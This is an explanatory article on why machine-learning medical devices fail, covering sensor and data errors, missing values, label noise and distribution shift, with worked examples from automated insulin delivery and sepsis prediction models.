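# Erroneous data and rare events as causes of failure in machine-learning medical devices

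## How does a machine-learning medical device turn data into a decision?

A machine-learning medical device uses a machine-learning model to produce at least part of its output. The model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is derived from example data, rather than written by an engineer as in ordinary software. The device's input may be an X-ray image, a set of laboratory results or a series of glucose readings, and its output may be a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a dose. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades in use, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025.

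A machine-learning medical device can fail even when its code has no bugs. A sensor may send a false value, or the patient may be unlike anyone in the model's training data. The resulting harm depends largely on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. A radiologist can overrule a mistaken mark on an image, but an insulin pump that sets its own doses may deliver the insulin before anyone looks. Many of these pumps, however, run on control rules that engineers designed by hand, and some may not use machine learning at all.

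### Fitting a model and testing it

To build a model, developers collect past cases for which they have both the input and the right answer. They choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers (parameters) in it, and a computer searches for the parameter values that make the error over those cases as small as possible. In symbols, training picks the rule f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

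where xᵢ is the input of case i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between the answer and the model's output.

As a simplified example, suppose developers want to forecast a person's glucose 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and choose the formula forecast = current reading + w × change over the last five minutes. The only parameter is w. If w = 4 fits the past cases best, a person whose reading rose from 170 to 180 over the last five minutes gets a forecast of 180 + 4 × 10 = 220. A modern image model may have millions of parameters, but fitting it still means finding the values that best match past cases.

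Developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training. The average error on those cases is a fair estimate of the error on future cases if both come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of patients, instruments and clinical practices. Classic machine-learning theory assumes that they do, but Guan and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in real-world practice. If a model scores 95% on adults from one hospital, the score is good evidence of how it will perform on similar adults, but weak evidence of how it will perform on children or at a hospital with a different scanner.

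A model also normally returns an answer for any input in the right format. If a sensor fault makes the reading in the toy example jump from 170 to 300, the forecast becomes 300 + 4 × 130 = 820 mg/dL, and the calculation does not flag the result as suspect. Similarly, a classifier with two labels, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", will usually divide 100% between them even when the image is blank. Somebody has to design a separate check to make the device withhold an answer. Guan and colleagues point out that without such a check, a single extreme laboratory result or unreadable image can lead to a confident but wrong prediction.

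### A false reading and an unfamiliar patient

An erroneous input is a value that reaches the model and does not correctly represent the patient, because it is wrong, late, missing or in the wrong unit. In insulin pumps, for example, the error can come from the continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, can make these estimates falsely high. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for SmartAdjust, the dosing software of the Omnipod 5 pump, includes a warning against using the software with this drug, because the false values could lead to too much insulin and dangerously low glucose. This could happen even when the software is working as designed.

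Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model and the data that it meets in use, even when every value is correct. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that developers trained on elderly patients and a clinic then uses on younger ones. The laboratory results of a 25-year-old may be flawless, yet the model's rule came from people in whom the same results arose under different circumstances. (Shift can also affect how common a disease is, or what a given finding means.)

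SmartAdjust has a similar gap, but in its testing. FDA lists pregnant women, critically ill patients and people on dialysis as groups in whom nobody had evaluated its safety. The FDA summary does not mention a training set. Even so, a dialysis patient's glucose reading can be accurate when there is no evidence to support dosing that patient automatically.

The two problems need different remedies. A better sensor or a second measurement can expose a false reading, but measuring the unfamiliar patient again only returns the same correct value. Guan and colleagues instead distinguish a change in the whole stream of data from a single irregular input, so they group one accurately measured but very unusual patient with a corrupted image. Their distinction suits a monitoring team that looks for patterns over time, but whether the value was correct matters more for tracing the cause of a particular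 wrong dose.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Some devices only give information to a clinician, who decides what to do. For example, a model may search health records for early signs of disease and show the clinician a risk score.

Other devices recommend a specific action. For example, the MiniMed Go app combines a glucose sensor with a connected insulin pen (Medtronic, 2026). It calculates doses and sends an alert after a missed dose, but the user still has to inject the insulin.

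Some devices carry out the decision themselves. One example is the iLet, an insulin pump from Beta Bionics. According to the indications for use that FDA (2023) cleared, its software "autonomously determines and commands" changes in insulin. The user enters a body weight at the start and announces meals, but does not approve the doses.

A single product can both recommend and act. The DEKA Loop is dosing software that FDA describes as a ported version of an earlier product, Tidepool Loop. It raises, lowers and suspends the background flow of insulin without user confirmation. When it forecasts high glucose, it can also recommend an extra dose, which the pump delivers only after the user confirms it. The user therefore has a chance to reject an extra dose based on a false CGM reading, but changes to the background flow have no such check. Even with the check, a user who sees the same false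 reading on the screen has little reason to refuse the dose unless other information contradicts it.

### Insulin and its two dangers

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the body's cells. People with the disease need to take insulin for the rest of their lives. They take basal insulin, the low, steady supply that the body needs even without food, and boluses, which are larger doses given at once to cover a meal or bring down high glucose.

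Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low glucose, usually defined as below 70 mg/dL. Severe hypoglycemia can cause a seizure, coma or death. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The review *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* describes a landmark 1993 trial which found that intensive insulin treatment reduces long-term damage to small blood vessels, but such treatment also raises the risk of hypoglycemia. Insulin needs vary with food, exercise and daily routine, so no fixed dose can reliably prevent both high and low glucose.

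Both dangers occurred in the main trial of the Omnipod 5, where FDA counted three cases of severe hypoglycemia and one of ketoacidosis among 240 people over about three months. FDA attributed none of the hypoglycemia cases to automated delivery or a system malfunction, and the ketoacidosis followed a suspected failure at the infusion site, where insulin enters the skin. A later trial in 132 people compared the Omnipod 6 controller with its predecessor and recorded neither event, according to a summary by the manufacturer, Insulet, which FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter.

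### One five-minute cycle

An automated insulin delivery (AID) system connects a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), an insulin pump and software, called the controller, that calculates the dose. Suppose the wearer is asleep at 3 a.m. and the sensor estimates glucose at 180 mg/dL, up from 170 five minutes earlier.

The sensor sends its reading to the pump by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. SmartGuard, the controller of the MiniMed pumps, has no direct connection to the sensor. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for SmartGuard explains that the pump receives the reading and passes it to an algorithm embedded in the pump's software. The algorithm therefore works only with the data that the pump gives it.

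Many controllers next forecast where glucose is heading. The horizon varies a good deal between products:

- 30 minutes for Control-IQ+, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*;
- 60 minutes for the Omnipod 6;
- up to six hours for the DEKA Loop, which draws on earlier readings and the history of insulin delivery.

The controller then compares the forecast with a target, which an Omnipod 6 user can set between 100 and 150 mg/dL, and calculates a dose. For the sleeper at 180 and rising, the dose will probably be somewhat larger than the usual background rate. The pump delivers a very small bolus under the skin, and the cycle repeats every five minutes with a new reading, or 288 times a day.

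Repeating the cycle lets the system correct some mistakes. If a dose was slightly too large and the sensor is accurate, later readings fall and the controller reduces insulin. A sensor that keeps reading too high prevents this correction, because every new cycle uses a false reading. If readings stop, the system can detect the gap. After 20 minutes without data, the Omnipod 6 switches to a restricted mode that caps basal insulin.

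Meals are the main part of the cycle that still needs a person. Insulin delivered under the skin takes time to reach the blood, so a controller that responds only after glucose rises from a meal starts late. According to the review *Closed-loop systems*, all commercial systems are therefore "hybrid" and require users to enter carbohydrates or announce the meal. MiniMed (2026), Medtronic's former diabetes business, still calls its fully closed-loop version investigational.

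### Which controllers are learned?

The review *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* sorts commercial controllers into three families. The oldest idea in engineering terms is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the insulin rate from the gap e between measured glucose and the target:

rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (e added up over time) + K₃ × (speed at which e is changing)

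For the sleeper above, with a target of 110 mg/dL, e is 70 mg/dL and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. Engineers choose the weights K₁, K₂ and K₃. The formula is easy to inspect, but it does not forecast a meal's effect. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, another review, notes that PID control therefore responds only after glucose has left the target.

Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of how insulin and food change glucose. It searches for the insulin rate that keeps forecast glucose closest to the desired level, and repeats the search as new readings arrive. Fuzzy-logic control, a form of rule-based control, imitates the decisions diabetes clinicians would make from the same readings.

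These families can include machine learning but don't have to. The model in a model-predictive controller may be a set of equations from physiology or, as *From algorithm to alarm* describes, a "black box" that learned its patterns from data. Manufacturers also add their own safety modules. The family name is therefore not enough to tell whether any part of a given pump was trained on data, and finding out requires the public documents on that product.

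| Controller | Documented behavior | Documented adaptation | Controller family | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 6 algorithm | Forecast and small bolus every 5 minutes | One adaptive rate, based on the user's insulin history and bolus behavior | Not given | FDA |
| iLet Dosing Decision Software | Separate controllers for basal, correction and meal doses | All three adapt continually | Not given | FDA |
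| SmartGuard | Automatic basal insulin and corrections; user gives meal boluses | "Adaptive control algorithms", without detail | Not given | FDA |
| Predictive Low Glucose technology | Suspends insulin for 30 minutes to 2 hours at a measured or forecast low | None described | Threshold rule | FDA |
| Control-IQ+ | Forecast, adjustment and automatic boluses | None described | Not given | Tandem Diabetes Care |

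None of these documents identifies a controller as a machine-learning model. The clearest candidates for hand-designed control are the threshold rule in the MiniMed pumps and the CamAPS FX controller from the British company CamDiab. The review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* lists CamAPS FX under model-predictive control. FDA (2024) cleared CamAPS FX, but the public FDA file may not help much, because the third-party record *K232603 CamAPS FX* shows that CamDiab filed a "statement" (in effect a promise to supply safety information on request) instead of a public summary.

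Devices that adapt to the wearer are harder to classify. The Omnipod 6 adjusts a rate using the wearer's own history, which is learning in a modest sense, because one number changes with the data while the rest of the rule may stay fixed. The iLet adapts more. The earlier Control-IQ needed settings such as a basal rate and a correction factor (the expected fall in glucose from one unit of insulin), whereas the iLet starts from body weight and works out the rest. Beta Bionics calls this "lifelong adaptive learning" in the summary that FDA published, but the device description doesn't give the form of the algorithm or mention training on other patients' data. The algorithm could be a hand-designed controller with several self-adjusting parameters, or something closer to a fitted model.

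Beta Bionics (2026) describes its next algorithm, 3D Intelligence, as offering three "algorithm experiences", and RTTNews' *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (2026) reported its clearance on December 3, but neither source gives the type of algorithm. A controller can also change while the product name stays the same. Insulet's 2026 update to the Omnipod 5 added a lower glucose target and keeps the pump in automated mode through longer periods of high glucose, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet debuts latest enhancements to popular Omnipod insulin delivery system*. To find out what calculated a particular dose, an investigator therefore needs the software version as well as the name of the pump.

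## How does an erroneous input become a wrong output?

Investigators have to identify the software behind a dose and find out whether the numbers that reached the software were right. An error can enter at the sensor, in the laboratory, at a keyboard or in the transfer between two computer systems. The type of error affects how much damage it does and how easily anyone notices it.

### Nine kinds of input error

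Engineers sort sensor faults by the pattern of the readings over time. *Failure Detection in Sensors via Variational Autoencoders and Image-Based Feature Representation*, for example, lists spikes, frozen signals, constant bias and loss of signal. People and record systems also introduce errors into medical data. The table gives a simple example of each kind.

| Kind of error | Medical example |
|---|---|
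| Constant offset | A scale adds 3 kg to every patient's weight |
| Slow drift | A glucose sensor reads slightly lower with each day of wear |
| Spike | Fluid from a drip dilutes one blood sample, so hemoglobin appears to drop and then recover |
| Stuck value | A bedside monitor keeps sending a heart rate of 72 after its signal has frozen |
| Gap | An electrode comes off and the heart tracing stops |
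| Delay | A sensor under the skin lags behind blood glucose that is falling quickly |
| Wrong unit | Software treats a glucose of 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL) as 10 mg/dL |
| Wrong patient | A tube of blood carries another patient's name |
| Wrong setting | A user enters a body weight of 150 pounds as 150 kg |

Some input errors are routine. In intensive care, detached electrodes, patient movement and poor contact often interrupt the signal, according to *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026). Continuous glucose monitors (CGMs) have a built-in delay because they measure glucose in the fluid between cells. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains that this delay is minimal while blood glucose is steady.

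In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) measured how often a drip contaminates blood samples. They trained models to recognize the sudden drop and recovery in blood counts that contamination causes, and applied them to a year of results from two US institutions. The models flagged about 2% of the inpatient blood counts that had an earlier and a later result for comparison. The true share is probably nearer 4% or 5%, because in a test against expert review the models caught only 35–40% of contaminated samples, and about 81% of their flags were correct.

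The typical contaminated sample was about 13% drip fluid. At that dilution, a true hemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL appears as 6.96, just below the common transfusion threshold of 7. Maucione and colleagues judged 6–9% of the transfusions they could assess to be potentially unnecessary. Clinicians ordered those transfusions, but a model using the same blood count would have received the same false value.

Samples from the wrong patient are rarer, and they are harder to spot because the values, though they describe someone else, may all be accurate and medically plausible. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 samples, which they consider too low because hospitals under-report the problem.

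A wrong unit can lead a user to take the opposite of the treatment they need. Glucose in mmol/L is multiplied by 18 to get mg/dL, so 10 mmol/L is 180 mg/dL, which is moderately high. If software treats the value as 10 mg/dL, it appears to show extreme hypoglycemia, and the user may eat sugar when they need insulin. FDA's *Public Message on LifeScan Blood Glucose Meters* (2005) warned that users of some meters could change the unit by accident while setting the date. Dropping a meter could also, very rarely, change the code setting that matched it to a vial of test strips. ACP's *Glucose meter recalled due to incorrect unit of measure* (2020) describes a US meter that left the factory set to mmol/L, with no reported injuries.

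Units also differ between hospital databases, and sometimes within one, so *SurvBench* (2025), a tool for preparing hospital records, has to convert temperatures, weights and laboratory values. Chatbots can introduce unit errors themselves. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) gave three models the message "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?", and none checked the unit. A reading of 25 mg/dL is life-threateningly low, while 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL) is dangerously high.

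### Sensitivity and trends

How far an error moves the output depends first on the model's sensitivity to that input. For a small error, roughly,

output error = sensitivity × input error

where sensitivity is the change in output when the input rises by one unit. Take the earlier toy forecast, which adds four times the last five-minute change to the current reading. If the current reading is 10 mg/dL too high and the previous one is correct, the forecast is 50 mg/dL too high. The reading itself contributes 10, and the false change contributes 40.

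In other models, the same error can have no effect on the output. Suppose a model's output depends only on whether lactate, an acid that often builds up in the blood of severely ill patients, is above 2 mmol/L. An error that turns 2.5 into 3.0 doesn't change the output, but one that turns 1.9 into 2.1 does. Testing a model with one slightly wrong value may therefore make it look more robust than it is.

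Trend calculations can make small errors much larger. Suppose a person's glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 140 and then, five minutes later, 160. Each reading is wrong by only 10 mg/dL, in opposite directions. The apparent slope is

(160 − 140) / 5 = 4 mg/dL per minute

and a straight-line forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 160 + 30 × 4 = 280 mg/dL. The false slope accounts for 120 mg/dL of the error, and the last reading adds another 10. In general, if the two readings have errors e₁ and e₂,

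forecast error = e₂ + (e₂ − e₁) × (forecast horizon / time between readings)

A constant offset affects the forecast much less. If both readings are 10 mg/dL too high, e₂ − e₁ is zero and the forecast is wrong by only 10 mg/dL. *Continuous glucose control in the ICU*, the report of a 2013 expert meeting, notes that calculating the trend over a longer window filters out random noise but adds lag. If the two readings in the example had the same errors but were 30 minutes apart, the false slope would move the forecast by 20 mg/dL instead of 120, but the forecast would respond more slowly to a real fall in glucose.

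An error of 10 mg/dL, as in the example, is ordinary. *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring* tested a widely used CGM and found that its readings differed from a reference measurement by about 8–10% on average, depending on where people wore the sensor and how fast their glucose was changing. At 150 mg/dL, that is 12–15 mg/dL. Opposite errors five minutes apart are probably much less common, because consecutive readings from one sensor tend to share part of their error.

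Some CGMs use straight-line forecasts to trigger alerts 15–30 minutes ahead, according to the review *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. Another review, *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, describes a 2009 algorithm that stopped basal insulin for 90 minutes when it forecast glucose below 80 mg/dL within half an hour. One of its two forecasting methods was a straight line. If the errors above occurred in reverse order, a straight-line forecast would reach 20 mg/dL, and the algorithm would stop insulin for a person whose glucose was steady at 150 mg/dL. This calculation involves no machine learning, but a learned model that gives recent changes a large weight has the same weakness.

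### Filling in a missing value

Many models need a number in every field. When a value is missing, the software may repeat the last recorded value, interpolate linearly between the neighboring readings, or insert a typical value from the training data.

Consider an invented score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × lactate

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability that lets a model add up evidence. Log-odds of z correspond to a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A patient with a true lactate of 4.5 mmol/L has log-odds of 0.6, which is a risk of 65%. If nobody has measured the lactate and the software fills in a normal 1.0, the log-odds are −2.2 and the calculated risk is 10%, even though the patient is just as ill.

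Leaving out the lactate term does not solve the problem, because it has the same effect as entering a lactate of zero. The log-odds would be −3 and the risk 5%. A hospital may also fill in missing values differently from how the developers did during testing. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) calls the resulting difference between a model's tested performance and its performance in use "validation bias".

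### Sepsis models and tests that nobody ordered

Medical data are rarely missing at random. Clinicians order a lactate test when they suspect serious illness, so a missing result partly reflects their judgment that the patient is not seriously ill. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* that a sepsis model may therefore estimate a low risk simply because nobody ordered the test. A clinician who trusts the low score may then delay the test further, which keeps the score low.

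A missing lactate result can be a strong signal that a patient doesn't have sepsis. In the study's training group, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. By these percentages, only about 2% of the untested patients had sepsis, compared with 49% of the whole group, which the researchers had enriched with likely cases. A model that treats a missing lactate result as evidence against sepsis will therefore usually be right, but it will be wrong for patients whose sepsis the clinicians have overlooked, and those patients have the most to gain from a warning.

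Prasad and colleagues cite a published sepsis algorithm that replaced missing values with −9,999 because this improved its performance. In the invented score above, a lactate of −9,999 would give a risk of almost zero. A model built from thresholds could instead place all untested patients in a separate group and assign them the low risk that such patients had in the training data. Prasad and colleagues also cite a review of 107 clinical prediction algorithms, none of which had accounted for the information conveyed by whether a test was done.

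As an alternative, they built models that need no laboratory results. They trained the models on past records of 1,164 patients from one emergency department, tested them on 499 others from the same department, and then checked them on 784 later patients from four departments. The simpler model used only age, gender and measurements from triage, the first assessment on arrival. The second also used the answers to three yes/no questions and whether the patient had a major existing illness.

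In the test group, the simpler model had an AUC of 0.77 and the second 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Results in the four departments were similar, at 0.74–0.79 for the simpler model and 0.78–0.83 for the second. These are middling scores, but they do not depend on a clinician already suspecting sepsis. The study did not measure how often existing models falsely reassure clinicians, and Prasad and colleagues call the bias a theoretical risk.

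Results from a commercial product make the risk more credible. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of health-record software. The model's AUC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluid treatment. Early prediction is harder anyway, so clinicians' suspicion may not explain the whole drop. Still, an AUC of 0.47 means that the model was essentially no use for ranking patients by risk when a warning would have added most.

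### Values outside the fitted range

Training data constrain a model only where there are training cases. Guan and colleagues define a data anomaly as an input outside the "support" of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that the training data could have contained. Outside that set, the output depends on the type of model. The output of a straight-line formula keeps rising or falling as the input gets more extreme, while a model built from thresholds gives the same answer for every value past its last threshold. A neural network may do either, or behave less predictably.

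A value in the wrong units can easily fall outside the range. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives the example of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, entered as 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL. The correct value would be about 1.5 mg/dL, so the input is almost 90 times too large.

Some false values are obvious, such as the glucose values of 99,999 in the records used in *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery*. Others can resemble a real emergency. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes a slipped bladder catheter that records 32 °C because it is measuring closer to room temperature. A patient with severe hypothermia could have the same reading.

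A unit error may also produce a value well inside the range. A healthy lactate of 1.0 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If the 9 is entered into the invented sepsis score as mmol/L, the score returns a risk of 99%. Very ill patients can have a lactate of 9 mmol/L, so the value alone would not prove that anything was wrong.

### Errors in training data and labels

An input error during use affects the outputs calculated from it but does not change the model's rule, so the next correct input can still produce a correct answer. Errors in the training data change the rule, so the model can be wrong even when every later input is correct.

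Developers of glucose forecasting models, for example, often rely on food diaries. According to *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025), recorded meal times are often wrong by 15–30 minutes, carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20–40%, and many snacks are not recorded. In these records, glucose sometimes rises before a recorded meal or without one. A model fitted to them may learn too weak a link between food and glucose, which a user cannot correct by later entering every meal accurately.

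Labels, the answers a model is trained to predict, can be wrong too. Butler, Riley and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would learn to label COVID-19 as one of those conditions, even though the recorded symptoms and test results were correct.

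Random label errors can make a model underestimate risk. If a random 20% of sepsis patients are recorded as healthy, only 40% of patients whose true risk is 50% will have a sepsis label. A model that fits the labels perfectly will then estimate those patients' risk at 40%.

Some training methods correct for false labels, but a model trained with one can be accurate for the population and still make mistakes about individual patients. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) demonstrated this using five clinical datasets, relabeling 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive cases as negative. Developers usually don't know which labels are false, so they can't tell which patients the model gets wrong.

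Image models can also learn from details that have nothing to do with disease. If most pneumonia images came from one hospital and carried its printed mark, a model could learn to recognize the mark. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) notes that people usually discover such shortcuts only when the model begins to misclassify images without them.

Cleaning the training data can keep many sensor faults from affecting what a model learns. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026), which presents a machine-learning glucose forecaster, excluded stretches of data in which CGM readings changed by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes. It applied this and five other exclusion rules to all the data and kept 94.3% of the segments. But because it also cleaned the test set, the reported accuracy does not cover the excluded kinds of input, which a device in daily use may still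 receive. Cleaning can also remove real extremes, as *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* acknowledges about its own removal of outliers.

### Why a model's confidence often gives no warning

A model usually calculates a probability, such as a 10% risk or "95% confidence" in a diagnosis, from the same inputs and with the same rule as the output itself. The probability is therefore not an independent judgment of how reliable the output is, though it may look like one. In the sepsis example, the software returns 10% whether a laboratory measured the lactate of 1.0 or the software filled it in.

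Larger input errors can produce higher confidence. If the invented score receives a lactate of 4.5 mmol/L as 40.5, its value in mg/dL, the calculated risk is almost exactly 100%.

Checking a model's confidence against past outcomes may not expose a training error. Developers call a model calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it rates at 40% risk turn out to have the disease. But if the test records contain the same false labels as the training records, the 40% risk learned from the mislabeled sepsis data will look calibrated even though the true risk is 50%.

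Clinicians can often catch an error because they have information that the model lacks. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a study of a heart and lung intensive care unit, one participant described a monitor that alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm while the patient is brushing their teeth, which anyone at the bedside can see. Another participant asked how staff could tell the machine that its data might not be valid.

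### Experiments that corrupt the inputs

Researchers can measure these effects by deliberately corrupting correct data. *DynamicDx* (2026) tested AI models that diagnose patients from a video, answers about medical history, and investigations that the models order. The experimenters reversed a share of the history answers, for example from "yes" to "no", and left the video and investigation results unchanged. When 80% of the answers were reversed, every model's diagnostic accuracy fell, and ordering more investigations did not make up for the loss. The test may overstate the harm in a real consultation, because real histories seldom contain that many errors and the models could not ask new questions to resolve contradictions.

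*FlagGAM* (2026) hid 25% or 50% of the input values in three datasets, one of them on heart disease, or added random noise to the numbers, and measured how far each model's AUC fell. FlagGAM, the rule-based model the paper proposes, had the smallest average fall, partly because a missing value adds no evidence to its score. The paper cautions that the model with the smallest fall is not always the most accurate on damaged data. Random deletion is also an easier test than the missing data found in hospitals, because it removes lactate results from healthy and sick patients equally often.

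Wrong inputs can do little harm when a system keeps measuring their effects. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) tested a model-predictive insulin controller in a five-day simulation. When the basal insulin setting was persistently too low, glucose stayed in the target range 87.7% of the time and was too high for the other 12.3%. When carbohydrate entries were too low, the figures were 87.0% and 12.9%. The controller could detect the shortage of insulin from the glucose readings, and it compensated partly by giving more automatic correction boluses.

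## Why do rare events make a working model fail?

A model can also fail when every input is correct and the software has not changed. This happens when the patients, the disease or the hospital's routines change so much that the model's rule no longer fits them. Epidemics, supply shortages and computer outages can cause such a change within days. These events are rare, so the data that developers use to build and test a model contain few examples of them.

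Slower changes also make models less accurate. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance suggested. Hospitals have years to notice a decline like that, but in the spring of 2020 they had about three weeks to notice one.

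### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs, Y for the outcome it predicts, and P for how often each value occurs. There are two ways to break down how often a given combination of inputs and outcome occurs:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs, such as the chance of sepsis in a patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L. P(X | Y) is the chance of the inputs given the outcome, such as the share of sepsis patients who have a lactate of 4 mmol/L. Guan and colleagues define three kinds of distribution shift by which part of the distribution differs between the source data (s), which developers used to build the model, and the target data (t), to which the model is applied in use.

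| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X) | P(Y \| X) | A hospital postpones routine operations, so a surgical risk model meets mostly older and sicker patients |
| Label shift | Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y) | P(X \| Y) | An outbreak makes a disease much more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | Pₛ(Y \| X) ≠ Pₜ(Y \| X) | P(X) | Vaccination lowers the risk of death for COVID-19 patients with the same age and X-ray findings |

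Covariate shift can make a model fail even though the link between inputs and outcome still holds, because the model only approximates that link, and the approximation is usually best where there were many training cases. Suppose the risk of dying after an operation is 1% at age 50 and doubles with every decade. A developer whose patients are nearly all between 50 and 60 fits a straight line through 1% at 50 and 2% at 60, which has very little error in that range. But the line predicts a risk of 4% at age 80, when the true risk is 8%, and 5% at age 90, when the true risk is 16%.

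One remedy is importance weighting, which makes some training cases count more than others:

weight of a case = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

Weighting counts a patient three times in training if that kind of patient is three times as common in the target data as in the source data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline tested this in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), using data from a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 others of a different age range. Weighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, probably because the flexible model already fitted both age groups and the weights only added noise.

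Weighting also requires the dataset to contain at least a few of the underrepresented cases. If a heart-failure dataset contains only men, as in an example from Dockès and colleagues, no choice of weights can make it represent women. Similarly, data collected before a pandemic contain no pandemic cases to weight.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once vaccines were in use. The paper classifies this as "data shift". Whether it is concept shift depends on the model's inputs. If vaccination status is not an input, the same X now carries a lower risk, so P(Y | X) has changed. If it is an input, vaccinated patients are a new kind of X, and the relationship between X and Y may still hold for unvaccinated patients. In both cases, the training data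 contain no vaccinated patients.

Real events seldom produce only one kind of shift. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures more common than not in healthcare.

### When a disease becomes rarer or more common

Label shift can make a model's alerts much less reliable even if the model recognizes the disease as well as before. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

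| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The general formula is

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

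Almost half of the alerts a nurse checked used to be correct. Now only one in seven is, so the nurse may start to ignore them. The AUC would not reflect this drop, because it measures only how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

The model's calculated risks also become wrong, but Dockès and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can correct them without a new model. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

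new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A patient with a calculated risk of 50% has odds of 1. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the prevalence odds fall from 10/90 to 2/98, which multiplies the patient's odds by about 0.18. The corrected risk is then 16%.

An outbreak has the opposite effect. More of the alerts are correct, but the calculated risks are too low. Guan and colleagues write that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. They also describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their calculated risks became less accurate, partly because the injury's frequency had changed.

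The correction works only if somebody knows the new prevalence and the disease still looks the same. Neither is likely in the first weeks of an epidemic of a new disease.

### One change in the data, several possible causes

The formulas describe what has changed in the data but not why, and the remedy often depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues (2026) give an invented example. A sepsis model works well at one hospital and poorly at another, where the vital signs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, which barely helps. They then find that the hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

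Suppose the average systolic blood pressure is 125 mmHg in the first hospital's records and 115 in the second's. If the second hospital has sicker patients, a reading of 95 means the same at both, and weighting may help. If its monitors instead read 10 mmHg too low, a patient with a reading of 95 has a true pressure of 105, and the model will tend to overestimate that patient's risk. Adding 10 to every reading from the second hospital corrects this error, but weighting does not.

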